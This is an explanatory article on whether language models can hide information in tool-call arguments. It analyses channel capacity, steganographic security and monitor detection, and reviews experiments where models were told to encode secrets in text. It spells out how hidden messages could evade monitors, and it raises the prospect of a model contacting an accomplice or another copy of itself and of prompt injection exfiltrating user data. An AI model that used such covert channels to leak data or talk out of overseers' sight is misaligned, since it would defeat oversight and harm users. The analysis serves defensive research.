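# Whether current language models can covertly encode information in tool-call arguments

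## What leaves the system when a model calls a tool

By itself, a large language model can only read and write text. Developers connect it to tools so that it can search the web or run calculations. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. Software outside the model acts on the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. The content the model fills into the request is the argument, which can be a search query, a web address, a parameter value or a piece of code.

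When a model calls a search tool, its query goes to a search company, and when it opens a web page, the address goes to whoever runs the site. Both leave before the user sees any of the answer. A model using these tools is therefore sending text to outsiders, and it chooses most of that text itself. If the model could hide extra information there in a form that nobody checking the traffic would notice, it would have what security researchers call a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The hidden information is the payload, and the channel's capacity is the most bits it can carry per use.

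Security engineers worry that an attacker will get a model to smuggle out a company's data through its tool calls, while AI safety researchers are concerned that a model with aims of its own might use the same route to reach an accomplice or another copy of itself. Both groups need to know what ordinary tool calls look like.

### One question, four calls

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT writes its own search query rather than forwarding the question as typed, reads the results, and may then send a narrower query. The table shows both queries as OpenAI gives them. The other two rows, a page fetch and a small calculation, are invented to continue the example.

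| Call | Argument | Who receives it outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Search | `CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025` | The search company |
| Search | `CHS-114 conference 2025` | The search company |
| Page fetch | `example.com/chs-114-results` | The website, and any proxy on the way |
| Code run | `python3 -c "print(9 / 31)"` | The machine that runs the code |

The model took the name of the drug candidate "CHS-114" from the first results and searched for it, although the researcher had never typed it. This is normal and useful, but it also raises the question of hidden content, because the model chooses the words in an argument and other words would often have worked just as well.

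The search company receives the query text exactly as the model wrote it. OpenAI says it doesn't pass on the user's IP address or account information, though it may send a general location. For business and university workspaces, OpenAI describes sending Bing "disassociated" queries, meaning queries with no account attached, which protects the user's name but not the content of the query.

A website's server receives everything in the address, including any parameters at the end. OWASP's *9.3 Sensitive data does not get sent in the URL*, a rule from a widely used set of web security guidelines, tells developers to keep personal data and passwords out of addresses because browser histories and the logs of servers and proxies record them. Anthropic's *Server tools*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, similarly warns that even when an operator has arranged for Anthropic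 to retain nothing, the publishers of the sites Claude visits may keep the parameters.

Code execution can be the most contained kind of tool call. In Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, commands run in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access, so the text of a command reaches only Anthropic's machines and the operator's records. Code running on a developer's own computer may have network access. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, asks the user for approval the first time a command needs a new network domain. In its automatic mode, the model lists the hosts a command needs, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into acceptable and not) reviews that list with the command.

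Anthropic also returns each call it executes, along with the result, to the operator, the business or developer whose product the model runs in. The operator can therefore normally read every query. In newer versions of the search tool, however, Claude can write code that runs the searches and filters the results. The response includes these nested searches by default, but Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a setting that drops them once the code has finished. An operator who turns this setting on to reduce clutter loses the easiest record of what the model sent.

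The user usually sees the least. Answers come with citations, but the operator decides whether the product also shows the queries. A monitor, meaning any person or program that inspects what passes, can sit at most of these points, but someone has to put it there. One request can also produce several queries. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research.

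### Three ways to send "London"

Reports of data leaving through tool calls often conflate three different things. They are easier to tell apart if the payload is the same in each case, such as the name of the user's home city.

A model can send information about the user openly. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a user asks where to find cars for sale nearby, and ChatGPT offers a link whose address ends in `car_search/London`. Following the link reveals to the car site where the user lives, which the user probably wants. Saved memories can also be sent this way. OpenAI notes that if a user once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may turn into a search for `good vegan restaurants San Francisco`. Sending information openly can still be a privacy problem, but a monitor can detect it by reading the link or search query.

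Plain encoding rewrites the same data in another alphabet. The best-known example, Base64, writes every six bits as one of 64 ordinary characters, so three bytes become four characters. "London" becomes `TG9uZG9u`. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for the method, describes its use for storing or moving data through systems that accept only basic text characters. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns PDF files in Base64, so the presence of a Base64 string doesn't prove that a model is hiding information. Base64 uses no key, and anyone who recognises the format can reverse it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack that uses the Base64 variant for web addresses, and notes that this gives no cryptographic confidentiality.

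Steganography hides a message so that an observer does not notice there is one. Here is a note about a picnic:

> Lunch is at noon. Olives and bread will be on the table by the gate. Nobody needs to bring plates. Drinks are in the cooler. Our tent keeps the rain off. Neighbours are welcome.

The first letters of the sentences spell the city. It's a children's trick, and it fails as soon as someone thinks to check the initials, but someone does have to think of it. `TG9uZG9u` practically asks a reader to look closer, while the picnic note reads like a picnic note. (Encryption is different again. It scrambles a message with a key, so the monitor can't read it but can generally see that something unreadable went past.)

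The difference determines which defences can work. A filter that searches for the word "London" catches the link, catches the Base64 string only if it decodes it first, and misses the picnic note, which doesn't contain the word. A payload may also go unnoticed because nobody was reading the calls. In that case, an undetected Base64 string is evidence about the monitoring, but little evidence of how well the model can hide information.

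### Where a reason to send might come from

The easiest way to make a model send more than the task needs is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about the security of language models, warns that when a model can fetch pages, malicious instructions can get into its context and cause it to send private data to an address the attacker controls.

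Anthropic warns operators that its fetch tool can leak data, and restricts the tool in response. Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the user's messages, in results from the operator's own tools, or in earlier search and fetch results. It can't fetch an address it has made up or one that comes from the code container. Addresses can be at most 250 characters long. Willison had briefly hoped that the rule would allow only addresses from the user's own prompts, but noted that the actual list is wider. Anthropic says some risk remains, and suggests turning the tool off where leaks are a serious concern.

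Search has no equivalent of that rule. A search query that the model may not compose is hardly a search query.

### Prisoners and confined programs

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described both halves of this problem in 1984 in a scenario called the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden's agents carry their letters, and the warden allows the exchange only if he can read everything. He also hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners therefore need to hide their plans in letters the warden will inspect, and to tell real letters from fakes.

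Simmons's solution hid the secret in the authentication bits, which let the receiver verify where a letter came from. He later summarised the scheme in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. Suppose each letter carries *m* bits of open message and *r* bits of authentication. The prisoners can use *l* of the authentication bits, with *l* smaller than *r*, as a hidden channel without changing the open message. This reduces the protection against forgery from *r* bits to *r* − *l*. For example, if they use 8 of 20 authentication bits for the hidden channel, 12 still protect against forgery. Simmons added that, under reasonable conditions, the warden would find it about as hard to detect the channel as to break the underlying cipher.

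Simmons's roles also apply to tool calls. The model is the sender, the monitor is the warden, and the receiver is anyone who can both see the argument and recover the payload from it. This limits who can be the receiver. For example, the owner of a small website can read the addresses people request from that site, but not the queries they type into a search engine. Wording leaves room for a hidden message, as authentication bits did in Simmons's work, because a search for CCR8 drugs works about equally well in several phrasings.

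The other precursor is the confinement problem, which Lampson (1973) named in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure the program passes none of it back to its owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as a file that the owner collects later. Others are less obvious. For example, the owner has to receive a bill for the service, so the program can encode data in the bill. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

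Lampson would have classed a search query, like the bill, as a legitimate channel that someone misuses. He kept "covert" for channels that nobody intends for communication at all, such as a program's effect on how fast the machine runs. Later writers use the word more loosely, so that a payload in the wording of a query counts as covert because the query is meant to carry search terms, not the user's home city.

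Lampson's remedy was masking, which requires the customer to determine everything the program sends through such channels. For web search, the operator would have to write the queries, which defeats the purpose of giving the tool to a model. Anthropic's rule for page fetches is a partial version of masking. The model can only choose among addresses supplied by the user and the search results, though its choice still conveys a little information to anyone who knows the options. Lampson also assumed that a confined program keeps no memory between calls. That assumption fails if the operator chooses to reuse Anthropic's code container, since files can then persist for up to 30 days.

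Where full enforcement costs too much, Lampson offered a cheaper option: accept some leakage and bound the capacity.

### Why a cap on the answer misses the calls

The same idea appears in proposals for keeping a very capable AI safe. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions, and finds that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. The answers can still affect the world, because someone reads them and may act on them.

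Capping the output is appealing because it limits the messages a model can send. An answer of *n* bits selects one of 2^*n* possible messages, so a yes or no selects one of two, and ten bits select one of 1,024. A page of free prose selects from a far larger set, which includes pages that manipulate the reader or carry instructions to a third party. A smaller set leaves less room for either. A cap makes the AI less useful, but the limit holds even if nobody understands what the AI is doing.

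If the oracle has a search tool, a cap on its reply no longer limits how much information leaves the system. For example, an operator might ask whether CHS-114 is ahead of its rivals and allow only a one-bit reply. If the model runs ten five-word searches before replying, it sends fifty words of its own choosing to a company the operator doesn't control, and the cap counts none of them. How many bits those words could hide depends on how freely the model can vary the wording.

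Strictly speaking, the system stopped being an oracle when it got the tool, because a search is an action in the world. Lampson also had a rule that if a confined program calls another program the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Nobody will confine a search engine for one customer, so an operator who wants the cap to limit what leaves the system has to count every tool-call argument against it, along with the answer.

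### Can and would

Interpreting nearly all of the evidence also requires distinguishing a model's capability, which is what it can do when asked or trained to, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. A model might be very good at hiding messages but never do it, or it might try repeatedly and do it badly.

Most of the experiments measure capability. *NEST* (2026), a paper on hidden messages in models' written reasoning, reviews the earlier tests. In most of them, researchers prompted the model to pass a hidden message or trained it towards encoded text. In one evaluation, for instance, models had to hide a password inside a long ID. These results give a rough lower bound on what models can do, but they don't show that a model would hide information on its own initiative.

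A capability score can reflect willingness as well as ability. *StegoMemory* (2026) tested thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 on hiding a message in the first letters of ordinary sentences. On average, 21% of replies were refusals, 24% were botched encodings and 56% were correct. Claude Opus 4 and Mistral both got 48% right, but Opus 4 refused 42% of the time and botched 10%, while Mistral refused 7% and botched 45%. Excluding refusals, Opus 4 succeeded in about 83% of its attempts and Mistral in about 52%.

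A refusal doesn't measure propensity either, because it shows how a model responds when asked to hide information, while the safety concern is that a model might do so unasked. Evidence on this has to come from models that weren't told to hide anything, whether in training runs or in systems already in use, including OpenAI's 2026 incidents.

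## Theory: how many bits an argument can carry

For the biotech researcher's question, `CCR8 clinical trials` and `CCR8 drug trials` would return mostly the same pages, so the model could use either. If a sender and a receiver have agreed that "clinical" means 0 and "drug" means 1, the choice carries one bit. A choice among four interchangeable phrasings can carry two bits, and a choice among eight can carry three. In general, picking one of *k* equally acceptable arguments carries log₂(*k*) bits, because *n* bits can take 2^*n* values and each value needs its own argument.

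At three bits per query, the number of queries a message needs depends on what the two sides share beforehand. "London" takes 48 bits, or sixteen queries, when stored as ordinary bytes, and about 28 bits, or ten queries, when spelled in a 26-letter alphabet. If both sides hold the same numbered list of 1,000 cities, it takes ten bits, or four queries.

The order of an argument's fields can also carry information. Many tool calls use JSON, a text format that lists named fields, and software that reads JSON normally ignores their order. Eight fields can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, so their order carries at most log₂(40,320) ≈ 15.3 bits. The receiver has to see the original text to recover these bits, because any program that reads and rewrites the JSON along the way may reorder the fields.

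Base64 carries 6 bits per character, far more than choices of phrasing can. But a string reaches that density only if it uses all 64 characters about equally often, which ordinary words and search terms don't.

### When some choices are likelier than others

Counting options is the right way to measure capacity if the monitor only checks whether each query makes sense. A monitor that keeps records can also detect changes in how often the model uses each word. Suppose a model normally writes "clinical" in 75% of such queries and "drug" in 25%. If it uses that choice to hide a random bit in every query, the split moves to 50–50, and a monitor that counts the words will eventually detect the change.

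To keep the usual split, the model has to send less than one bit per query. Shannon entropy gives the limit. For options with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

which comes to 0.81 bits for the 75–25 split. When all *k* options are equally likely, the formula gives log₂(*k*) again. Any unevenness lowers it.

An argument's entropy limits how many hidden bits it can carry, because the receiver learns the payload only from the argument, and on average an observation can't convey more information than its own entropy. If the arguments must also keep their normal frequencies, the limit is their normal entropy, and no scheme can exceed it without changing those frequencies. Boris Ryabko and Daniil Ryabko showed in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) that a sender can approach this limit for sources in which each item depends on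 a limited number of earlier ones. In their system, the number of hidden bits per item approaches the entropy as the blocks of text get longer.

The relevant entropy is that of the argument given the task. The queries in a company's search logs vary widely, mostly because people ask about different things. A monitor who can read the conversation can account for that variation, so only the remaining variation can hide information. A monitor who sees only the queries has to tolerate more variation, so more can be hidden. If the operator turns off random sampling and the monitor can rerun the same model on the same conversation, the monitor expects one particular query, and the argument can hide almost no bits.

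The JSON figure is also lower if the model usually lists the fields in the same order. Suppose a model follows the order in the tool's documentation 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other orders uniformly at random. For eight fields, the entropy of the order is then about 0.23 bits, compared with 15.3 if every order were equally likely.

### What the task leaves open

The invented examples in this table assume that every option is equally likely, so each figure is the most the choice could carry.

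| Argument | What the task leaves open | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | Eight interchangeable phrasings | 3 bits |
| Parameter with fixed options | Four ways to sort the results | 2 bits |
| Page address | Which of ten search results to open | 3.3 bits |
| JSON object | The order of eight fields | 15.3 bits |
| Random identifier | All 128 bits | 128 bits |

A search query can work with synonyms, extra terms or odd word order, so the model has more freedom in writing one than in writing most everyday arguments. It has less freedom when the subject has an exact name, such as CHS-114, because there are few sensible ways to search for it without using that name.

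Often only one value of a parameter fits the user's request. If the user asked for the newest results first, the sort order is fixed and carries no bits. Free-text parameters behave like queries.

A web address has to be exact or the page won't load, so a model restricted to addresses it has already seen can only choose which pages to open and in what order. Opening three of ten results in a chosen order gives 720 possibilities, or 9.5 bits. An address that the model composes itself can carry much more, because its parameters can hold almost any string. At six bits a character, Anthropic's limit of 250 characters would still allow up to 1,500 bits, so the ban on invented addresses restricts this channel far more than the length limit does.

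Some services expect each request to include a long random identifier, and an encrypted payload looks exactly like one. The argument can then carry as many hidden bits as the field can hold, and no monitor can tell the difference from the text. The operator can prevent this by having its own software generate the identifier instead of letting the model choose it.

### How little freedom code leaves

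Research on watermarks suggests that hiding information in code is difficult, even though programs are long and two programmers rarely write the same one. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a developer later recognise which model produced a text, and adding one to code must leave the program working. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) attributes the difficulty to syntax rules, which leave only a few candidates for the next token (a word or fragment of a word), so a strong signal can break the program and a weak one is hard to detect.

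*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a scheme that embeds 24 bits in a Python file. Earlier schemes that could mark finished code from any model carried at most 4 bits, enough to tell sixteen models apart. The new scheme gets 2 bits from each variable name by choosing among four styles, such as `num_val` and `NumVal`, and 1 bit from each place where Python allows two equivalent forms, such as `x = x + 1` and `x += 1`. At six bits a character, 24 bits can spell a four-character string such as "gpt4".

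A watermark has to survive people editing the code, so Choi and colleagues use much of the available room for repetition and error correction. They use 32 bits to protect the 24, and spread those over about 42 usable places per file in one test set and 137 in a set of larger files. A sender whose code reaches the receiver unaltered could skip the repetition and hide more. It could also hide bits in comments, which the watermark does not use. But the watermark doesn't need to look natural. Its example output includes the line `0 == NumVal % i`, which few programmers would write, and a monitor who knows the model's usual style could notice several of those. So 24 bits per file is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Many tool calls also contain far less code than a file. The earlier calculation, `print(9 / 31)`, has no variable to rename and none of the interchangeable forms on the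 list.

More capable models may leave even less room of this kind. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) used Llama models to rewrite short programs and found that the larger models produced working code more often but left a weaker watermark. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) compared two open models of similar size on ordinary text. Hidden messages were harder to recover from Gemma2-9B, the model with lower entropy, and the paper tentatively attributes this to the model's greater confidence in each token. Both results concern randomness in the choice of the next token. Neither experiment measures a capable model's freedom to choose between whole approaches to a problem.

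### What it means to be undetectable

Christian Cachin gave the standard definition in 1998. He compared the distribution of normal text, *C*, with the distribution of text that carries hidden messages, *S*, and measured the gap by their relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(*C*‖*S*) = the sum over all texts *x* of *C*(*x*) log₂[*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)]

A scheme is ε-secure if this number is below ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. At zero, the two kinds of text have the same distribution, so no test can do better than guessing, however much computing power the monitor has.

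For the model that moves from a 75–25 split to 50–50, the relative entropy is about 0.19 bits per query. A single query reveals almost nothing, but relative entropy adds up over independent queries, and a simple test works well after 50 of them. A monitor that flags any model that writes "drug" at least 19 times in 50 will wrongly flag a normal model about 3% of the time and miss the hidden sender about 3% of the time.

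Cachin allowed the monitor unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009) requires only that no efficient program can distinguish messages with hidden content from normal ones, which is the usual standard in modern cryptography. The monitor knows what normal messages look like, knows the hiding method, and may even choose the messages to hide, but lacks only the key. The paper proves that hiding is possible under this definition exactly when one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples of normal messages. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist.

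The sender in their construction keeps drawing normal messages until the key maps one of them to the next piece of the payload. The number of draws roughly doubles with each additional bit, so hiding 3 bits takes about eight draws, 10 bits about a thousand, and 20 bits about a million. Hopper and colleagues also proved that no general-purpose scheme of this type can do much better, since a sender that draws *t* samples can hide at most about log₂(*t*) bits in each block. The min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely message, sets a second limit. For the 75–25 split it is 0.42 bits, about half the Shannon figure.

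In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022), Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues used couplings to describe which schemes meet Cachin's definition. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities for payloads and texts that leaves the distribution of each unchanged.

Suppose a model normally uses phrasing A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The payload is one random bit. The sender writes A for 0, and for 1 tosses a coin between B and C. The three phrasings come out at exactly their usual frequencies, and the receiver recovers the bit every time. A sender who ignored the payload and picked phrasings by habit would also keep the frequencies, but the receiver would learn nothing. Both procedures are couplings, and both are perfectly secure. They differ in the entropy of the pair (payload, text), which is 1.5 bits for the useful procedure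 and 2.5 for the useless one. The information that gets through is

H(payload) + H(text) − H(payload, text)

or 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit in the useful case and 1 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0 in the useless one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved both points in general: a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, and among those it carries the most information if and only if the joint entropy is as low as possible.

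They then hid random 80-bit strings in the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and of audio and image models. The measured divergence was no larger than computer rounding error, while that of earlier methods was generally many orders of magnitude higher. They also estimated that 30 seconds of synthetic speech could hide 225 kilobytes, but they probably meant kilobits. By their own figures, the audio model has 0.35 bits of entropy per sample, so the 720,000 samples in 30 seconds could carry at most 252,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes.

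Finding the best coupling exactly is computationally intractable in general, but fast approximations come within one bit of the lowest joint entropy. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) counts that bit as a continuing loss of capacity, and losing one bit would leave no capacity in a query with only 0.81 bits of entropy. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) adds that the method sometimes decodes bits wrongly and is slow with the large vocabularies of language models.

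### What the proofs assume

Each of these results depends on knowing what normal text looks like. In Cachin's model, all parties know its exact distribution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because normal content shifts over time and depends on context. In Hopper and colleagues' model, the sender needs only samples, but must be able to draw them independently and repeatedly from any point in the conversation. They warn that a real warden would exploit a source that doesn't allow this, such as a person asked to invent a thousand independent innocent messages. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, observe that false assumptions about sampling are often what breaks real systems, and that knowing too little about the preceding messages can be catastrophic.

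The sender also has to control how the text is chosen. In the coupling method, a program replaces the step that normally picks each token at random. The sender and receiver also need a secret key, which they must have exchanged earlier over a secure channel.

A message hidden in a tool call can also be hard for the receiver to decode. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024) describes a typical practical scheme in which the receiver recovers the message by simulating the sender's sampling step by step, which requires the same model and the same preceding text. A website owner who sees the requested URL has neither the user's conversation nor the model's earlier search results, so he can't reconstruct the probabilities the model sampled from. The method of Hopper and colleagues requires less of the receiver, who needs the key and the record of earlier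 messages between the two sides but no model of normal text.

Both definitions of security assume a monitor who only watches. A monitor who rewords each query before sending it on would damage most payloads, but would also make the search results somewhat worse.

### The square-root law

A sender that imitates its normal behaviour perfectly can hide the same number of bits in every call, so its total payload grows in proportion to the number of calls. If the imitation is imperfect, each call leaves a small trace, and the traces accumulate. The sender must then hide less and less per call to keep the risk of detection constant, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of calls.

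For example, suppose the 75–25 model hides a bit in only some of its queries, using a 50–50 choice in those and its normal habits in the rest. In 100 queries, a normal model writes "drug" about 25 times, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Each query with a hidden bit raises the expected count by 0.25, so about 17 of them shift the count by one standard deviation. In 10,000 queries, the standard deviation is 43, so the sender can hide about 173 bits for the same shift of one standard deviation, which is ten times as many bits in a hundred times as many queries. A sender that kept the 75–25 split exactly could hide up to about 8,100 bits in those 10,000 queries.

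Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved a version of the law for imperfect schemes in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009). Their proof assumes that the normal material follows a stationary Markov chain (each element depends statistically on recent ones, in a pattern that doesn't change) and that the sender's changes are independent of one another. They expected perfect schemes to remain unattainable for complex material such as digital media, because neither the sender nor the warden knows the source perfectly. In *The square root law of steganography* (2017), Ker distinguishes the theorem from the rule of thumb and considers the rule of thumb a robust guide.

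Other researchers are more cautious about the law. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it with "a pinch of salt", since some reasonable models allow a slightly larger payload and others allow one that grows in proportion to the traffic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the reason for caution that matters most for language models. A sender that writes the cover text itself can escape the law, unlike the classic sender, which alters an existing object such as a photograph.

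A model composing a search query writes the cover text itself, so the square root law doesn't automatically apply. The model avoids the law's limit only if its queries match its own normal distribution, and even a slight mismatch makes the limit apply again. The law also assumes a monitor who pools evidence across queries. A monitor who judges each query separately and keeps no counts can't accumulate evidence from small deviations.

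### What a model would have to do by itself

In the coupling experiments, a program wrapped around the language model hides the information. It reads the model's probabilities for the next token, combines them with a key, and picks the token. A model writing a tool call can't do this directly, because it produces only the probabilities, and separate software draws a token from them at random. To hide a bit reliably, the model has to work out which option the payload calls for and put nearly all the probability on it, while still choosing each option as often as it usually does over many calls. It would need to know those usual frequencies accurately, and nothing in a normal deployment gives it that information.

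A model with code execution could partly make up for this by running encryption or exact arithmetic in a container, but the commands would then appear in the operator's records. Code execution also doesn't supply the shared key. Two copies of a model have the same weights, but these can't serve as a secret key if a monitor runs the same model.

Experiments are needed to measure how well models hide messages without such help, and their success rates are weak evidence about these ceilings. The acrostics in *StegoMemory*, for example, would fail Cachin's test badly, because sentences whose initials spell a chosen word are rare in normal text.

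A real monitor may still miss them. The entropy ceiling applies to a monitor who knows the exact distribution of normal queries, which no operator does. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that shifting, context-dependent content makes both detecting and hiding messages harder. If the monitor reads queries one at a time and checks only whether they make sense, eight phrasings again carry the full three bits, however often the model normally uses each one.

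## Tests of models told to hide a message

Researchers usually measure how much a model can hide without a program's help by instructing it to hide a message. In the standard test, one copy of a model, the sender, gets an ordinary request (the cover task), a short secret and a rule for encoding it. The sender has to write an answer that both fulfills the request and carries the secret. Another copy, the receiver, gets the request, the answer and the rule, and has to work out the secret. Some tests add a monitor, which gets only the request and the answer and scores how suspicious the answer looks. The usual measure of success is the recovery rate, the share of secrets the receiver gets right.

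In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three small commercial models. The secrets were phrases such as "serene lakes" and "ocean trash". Four of the six rules encode the phrase in Base64, hexadecimal (base 16), binary digits, or a fixed substitution of one letter for another, but don't specify where in the answer the result should go. The other two spell the phrase with the first letters of the sentences, or of every other sentence. Each model wrote 400 answers under each rule, for a total of 7,200 across the three models, and then tried to decode its own. The table shows how many of the 400 secrets each model recovered under each rule.

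| Rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 345 | 330 | 341 |
| Hexadecimal | 290 | 324 | 343 |
| Binary | 20 | 52 | 331 |
| Letter substitution | 152 | 286 | 350 |
| Sentence initials | 316 | 243 | 395 |
| Every other sentence | 288 | 35 | 380 |

Across all six rules, Gemini recovered 89% of its secrets, Haiku 59% and GPT-5.4 mini 53%. The payloads were small, drawn from only 412 different phrases, so a receiver that had the list would need at most 8.7 bits to pick one out. The receivers in these tests didn't have the list and knew only that the secret was a phrase of up to four words and 20 characters.

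### What a recovery rate leaves out

Some of the recovered secrets were hardly hidden. Under the Base64 rule, 329 of GPT-5.4 mini's 400 answers contained the ordinary Base64 string for the phrase. The instructions asked for answers that would look normal to a monitor, but the recovery rate doesn't measure whether the answers did. In a separate run that added three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 9% of its secrets, and in most of those cases the sender had written the phrase out in its answer.

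Some of the failures were the receiver's. Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that searches each text for the secret without using the receiver's answer. The program reconstructed the secret in 168 texts where the receiver had missed it. These texts account for about 7% of all the failures, which is a minimum because the program recognises only the patterns its authors built into it.

Gemini's results under the binary rule depended heavily on those patterns. The rule turns each character into eight binary digits, yet none of Gemini's 400 answers contained the secret as a string of zeros and ones. Its receiver still recovered the secret from 331 of them. The researchers found that many of the texts carried the digits in the words themselves, using patterns the instructions hadn't mentioned. In some, a word with an odd number of letters stood for one digit and a word with an even number for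 the other. In others, the digit depended on which half of the alphabet the word's first letter came from. Each word encoded one bit, so the 12-character secret "Serene lakes" took 96 words.

Across all the rules, 706 texts carried their secret in a pattern of this kind that the instructions hadn't specified. Gemini wrote 675 of them (28% of its output), Haiku 23 and GPT-5.4 mini 8. To rule out coincidence, the researchers searched 1,500 texts for secrets that belonged to other texts, and found none. A match shows that someone who knows the pattern can recover the secret, but it doesn't prove that the model chose the pattern deliberately.

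Adding these patterns to the program reversed the ranking of the models. At first it had found the secret in 49% of GPT-5.4 mini's texts and 43% of Gemini's, which put Gemini last. Gemini then rose to 71%, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed at about 50%. For 946 recoveries, the program still found no pattern and the phrase didn't appear openly as consecutive words. Some of those texts may use patterns that nobody has identified yet, and others may hint at the phrase closely enough for the receiver to guess it.

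The word-length texts also read strangely. One, about a sports league, includes the sentence "Then the rival team bloc moved into force." When the researchers paired these texts with Gemini's normal answers, the monitor gave the text with the secret the higher suspicion score about 98% of the time. For the alphabet-half pattern, it did so 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini could hide a bit in every word, but hiding that much made its writing worse in a way that a monitor could notice.

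### Reading a changed message

A correct answer from the receiver doesn't show that it read the message accurately. Tailor and colleagues edited some of Gemini's texts to spell a different hidden phrase and gave them to a fresh receiver. When the edit replaced the whole phrase, the receiver returned the new phrase in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text. When the edit changed one letter, the receiver returned the new phrase in only 4 of 58 cases. In 44 it returned the old phrase, which it had never seen, and in the other 10 something else.

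Many of the edits produced misspellings, and the receiver may have corrected them. It read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us", and "pcean trash" as "pecan trash". The experiment doesn't show whether the model made these corrections while extracting the letters or afterwards. Either way, familiar English makes the channel look more reliable than it is. A receiver can repair one wrong letter in a phrase about the environment, but not in a password or an account number, where no character can be guessed from the rest.

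Receiving models also differ in skill far more than the recovery rates suggest. The researchers gave all three models the same 158 texts with secrets hidden in word-length patterns. Gemini recovered 157 secrets, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Haiku 1. GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku had trouble extracting the digits from the words. Even when the researchers told them the pattern and marked the passage, neither extracted the right digits from any of twelve such texts. When the researchers gave them the correct digits, GPT-5.4 mini decoded all twelve secrets and Haiku eleven.

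This matters for tool calls because the receiver doesn't have to be a language model. Someone who controls a website can run a program over the addresses that visitors request, and a program counts letters without mistakes. For such a receiver, the useful measurement is what the sender managed to write. A recovery rate can understate that, as it did for the 168 missed texts. It can also overstate how well a message was hidden or how exactly it arrived, and the percentage alone doesn't show which has happened.

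### Choosing between two words

One rule in the separate run resembles choosing between interchangeable phrasings of a search query. The sender had to use one word from each of four pairs, such as "likely" or "probably", so its four choices carried four bits. Gemini 3.5 Flash made all four choices correctly in all 400 answers, Haiku 4.5 in 99%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 57%. GPT-5.4 mini wrote and recovered the complete message in 73% of cases with two word pairs and in 56% with five.

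In this run, each model also rated its own answers for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini's ratings averaged 2.5 for normal answers and 0.5 for answers with hidden bits. Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini also rated the answers with hidden bits as less suspicious than normal ones, both with word pairs and with sentence initials. The comparison is rough because the normal answers weren't matched to the same requests, but the monitor clearly had little evidence to work with. It also judged each answer separately and didn't count words across answers.

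Hiding four bits in an answer of several sentences is easier than hiding them in a search query, because the answer has room for a sentence added only to include "probably", while a five-word search about CCR8 drugs doesn't. Still, the result shows that small models can follow a code made of word choices almost perfectly when they have the space.

### Hiding a number the model already knows

Artem Karpov's *NEST*, which first appeared in February 2026, tests a larger model on a more regular payload. The later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 34 models from six families, including Claude, GPT, Grok and DeepSeek. Each model answered an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before breakfast, and encoded a sequence of numbers in the first letters of its sentences. A table in the prompt, shuffled for each trial, assigned a letter to each digit. Karpov switched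 off the models' private reasoning where possible, so they had to encode the numbers as they wrote.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best. On four-digit sequences, it got 92% of the digits right and reproduced the entire sequence in 54% of trials. Grok Code Fast scored 37% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 24%. Opus 4.5 never got a whole sixteen-digit sequence right, and on fifty-digit sequences it encoded only 12% of the digits correctly.

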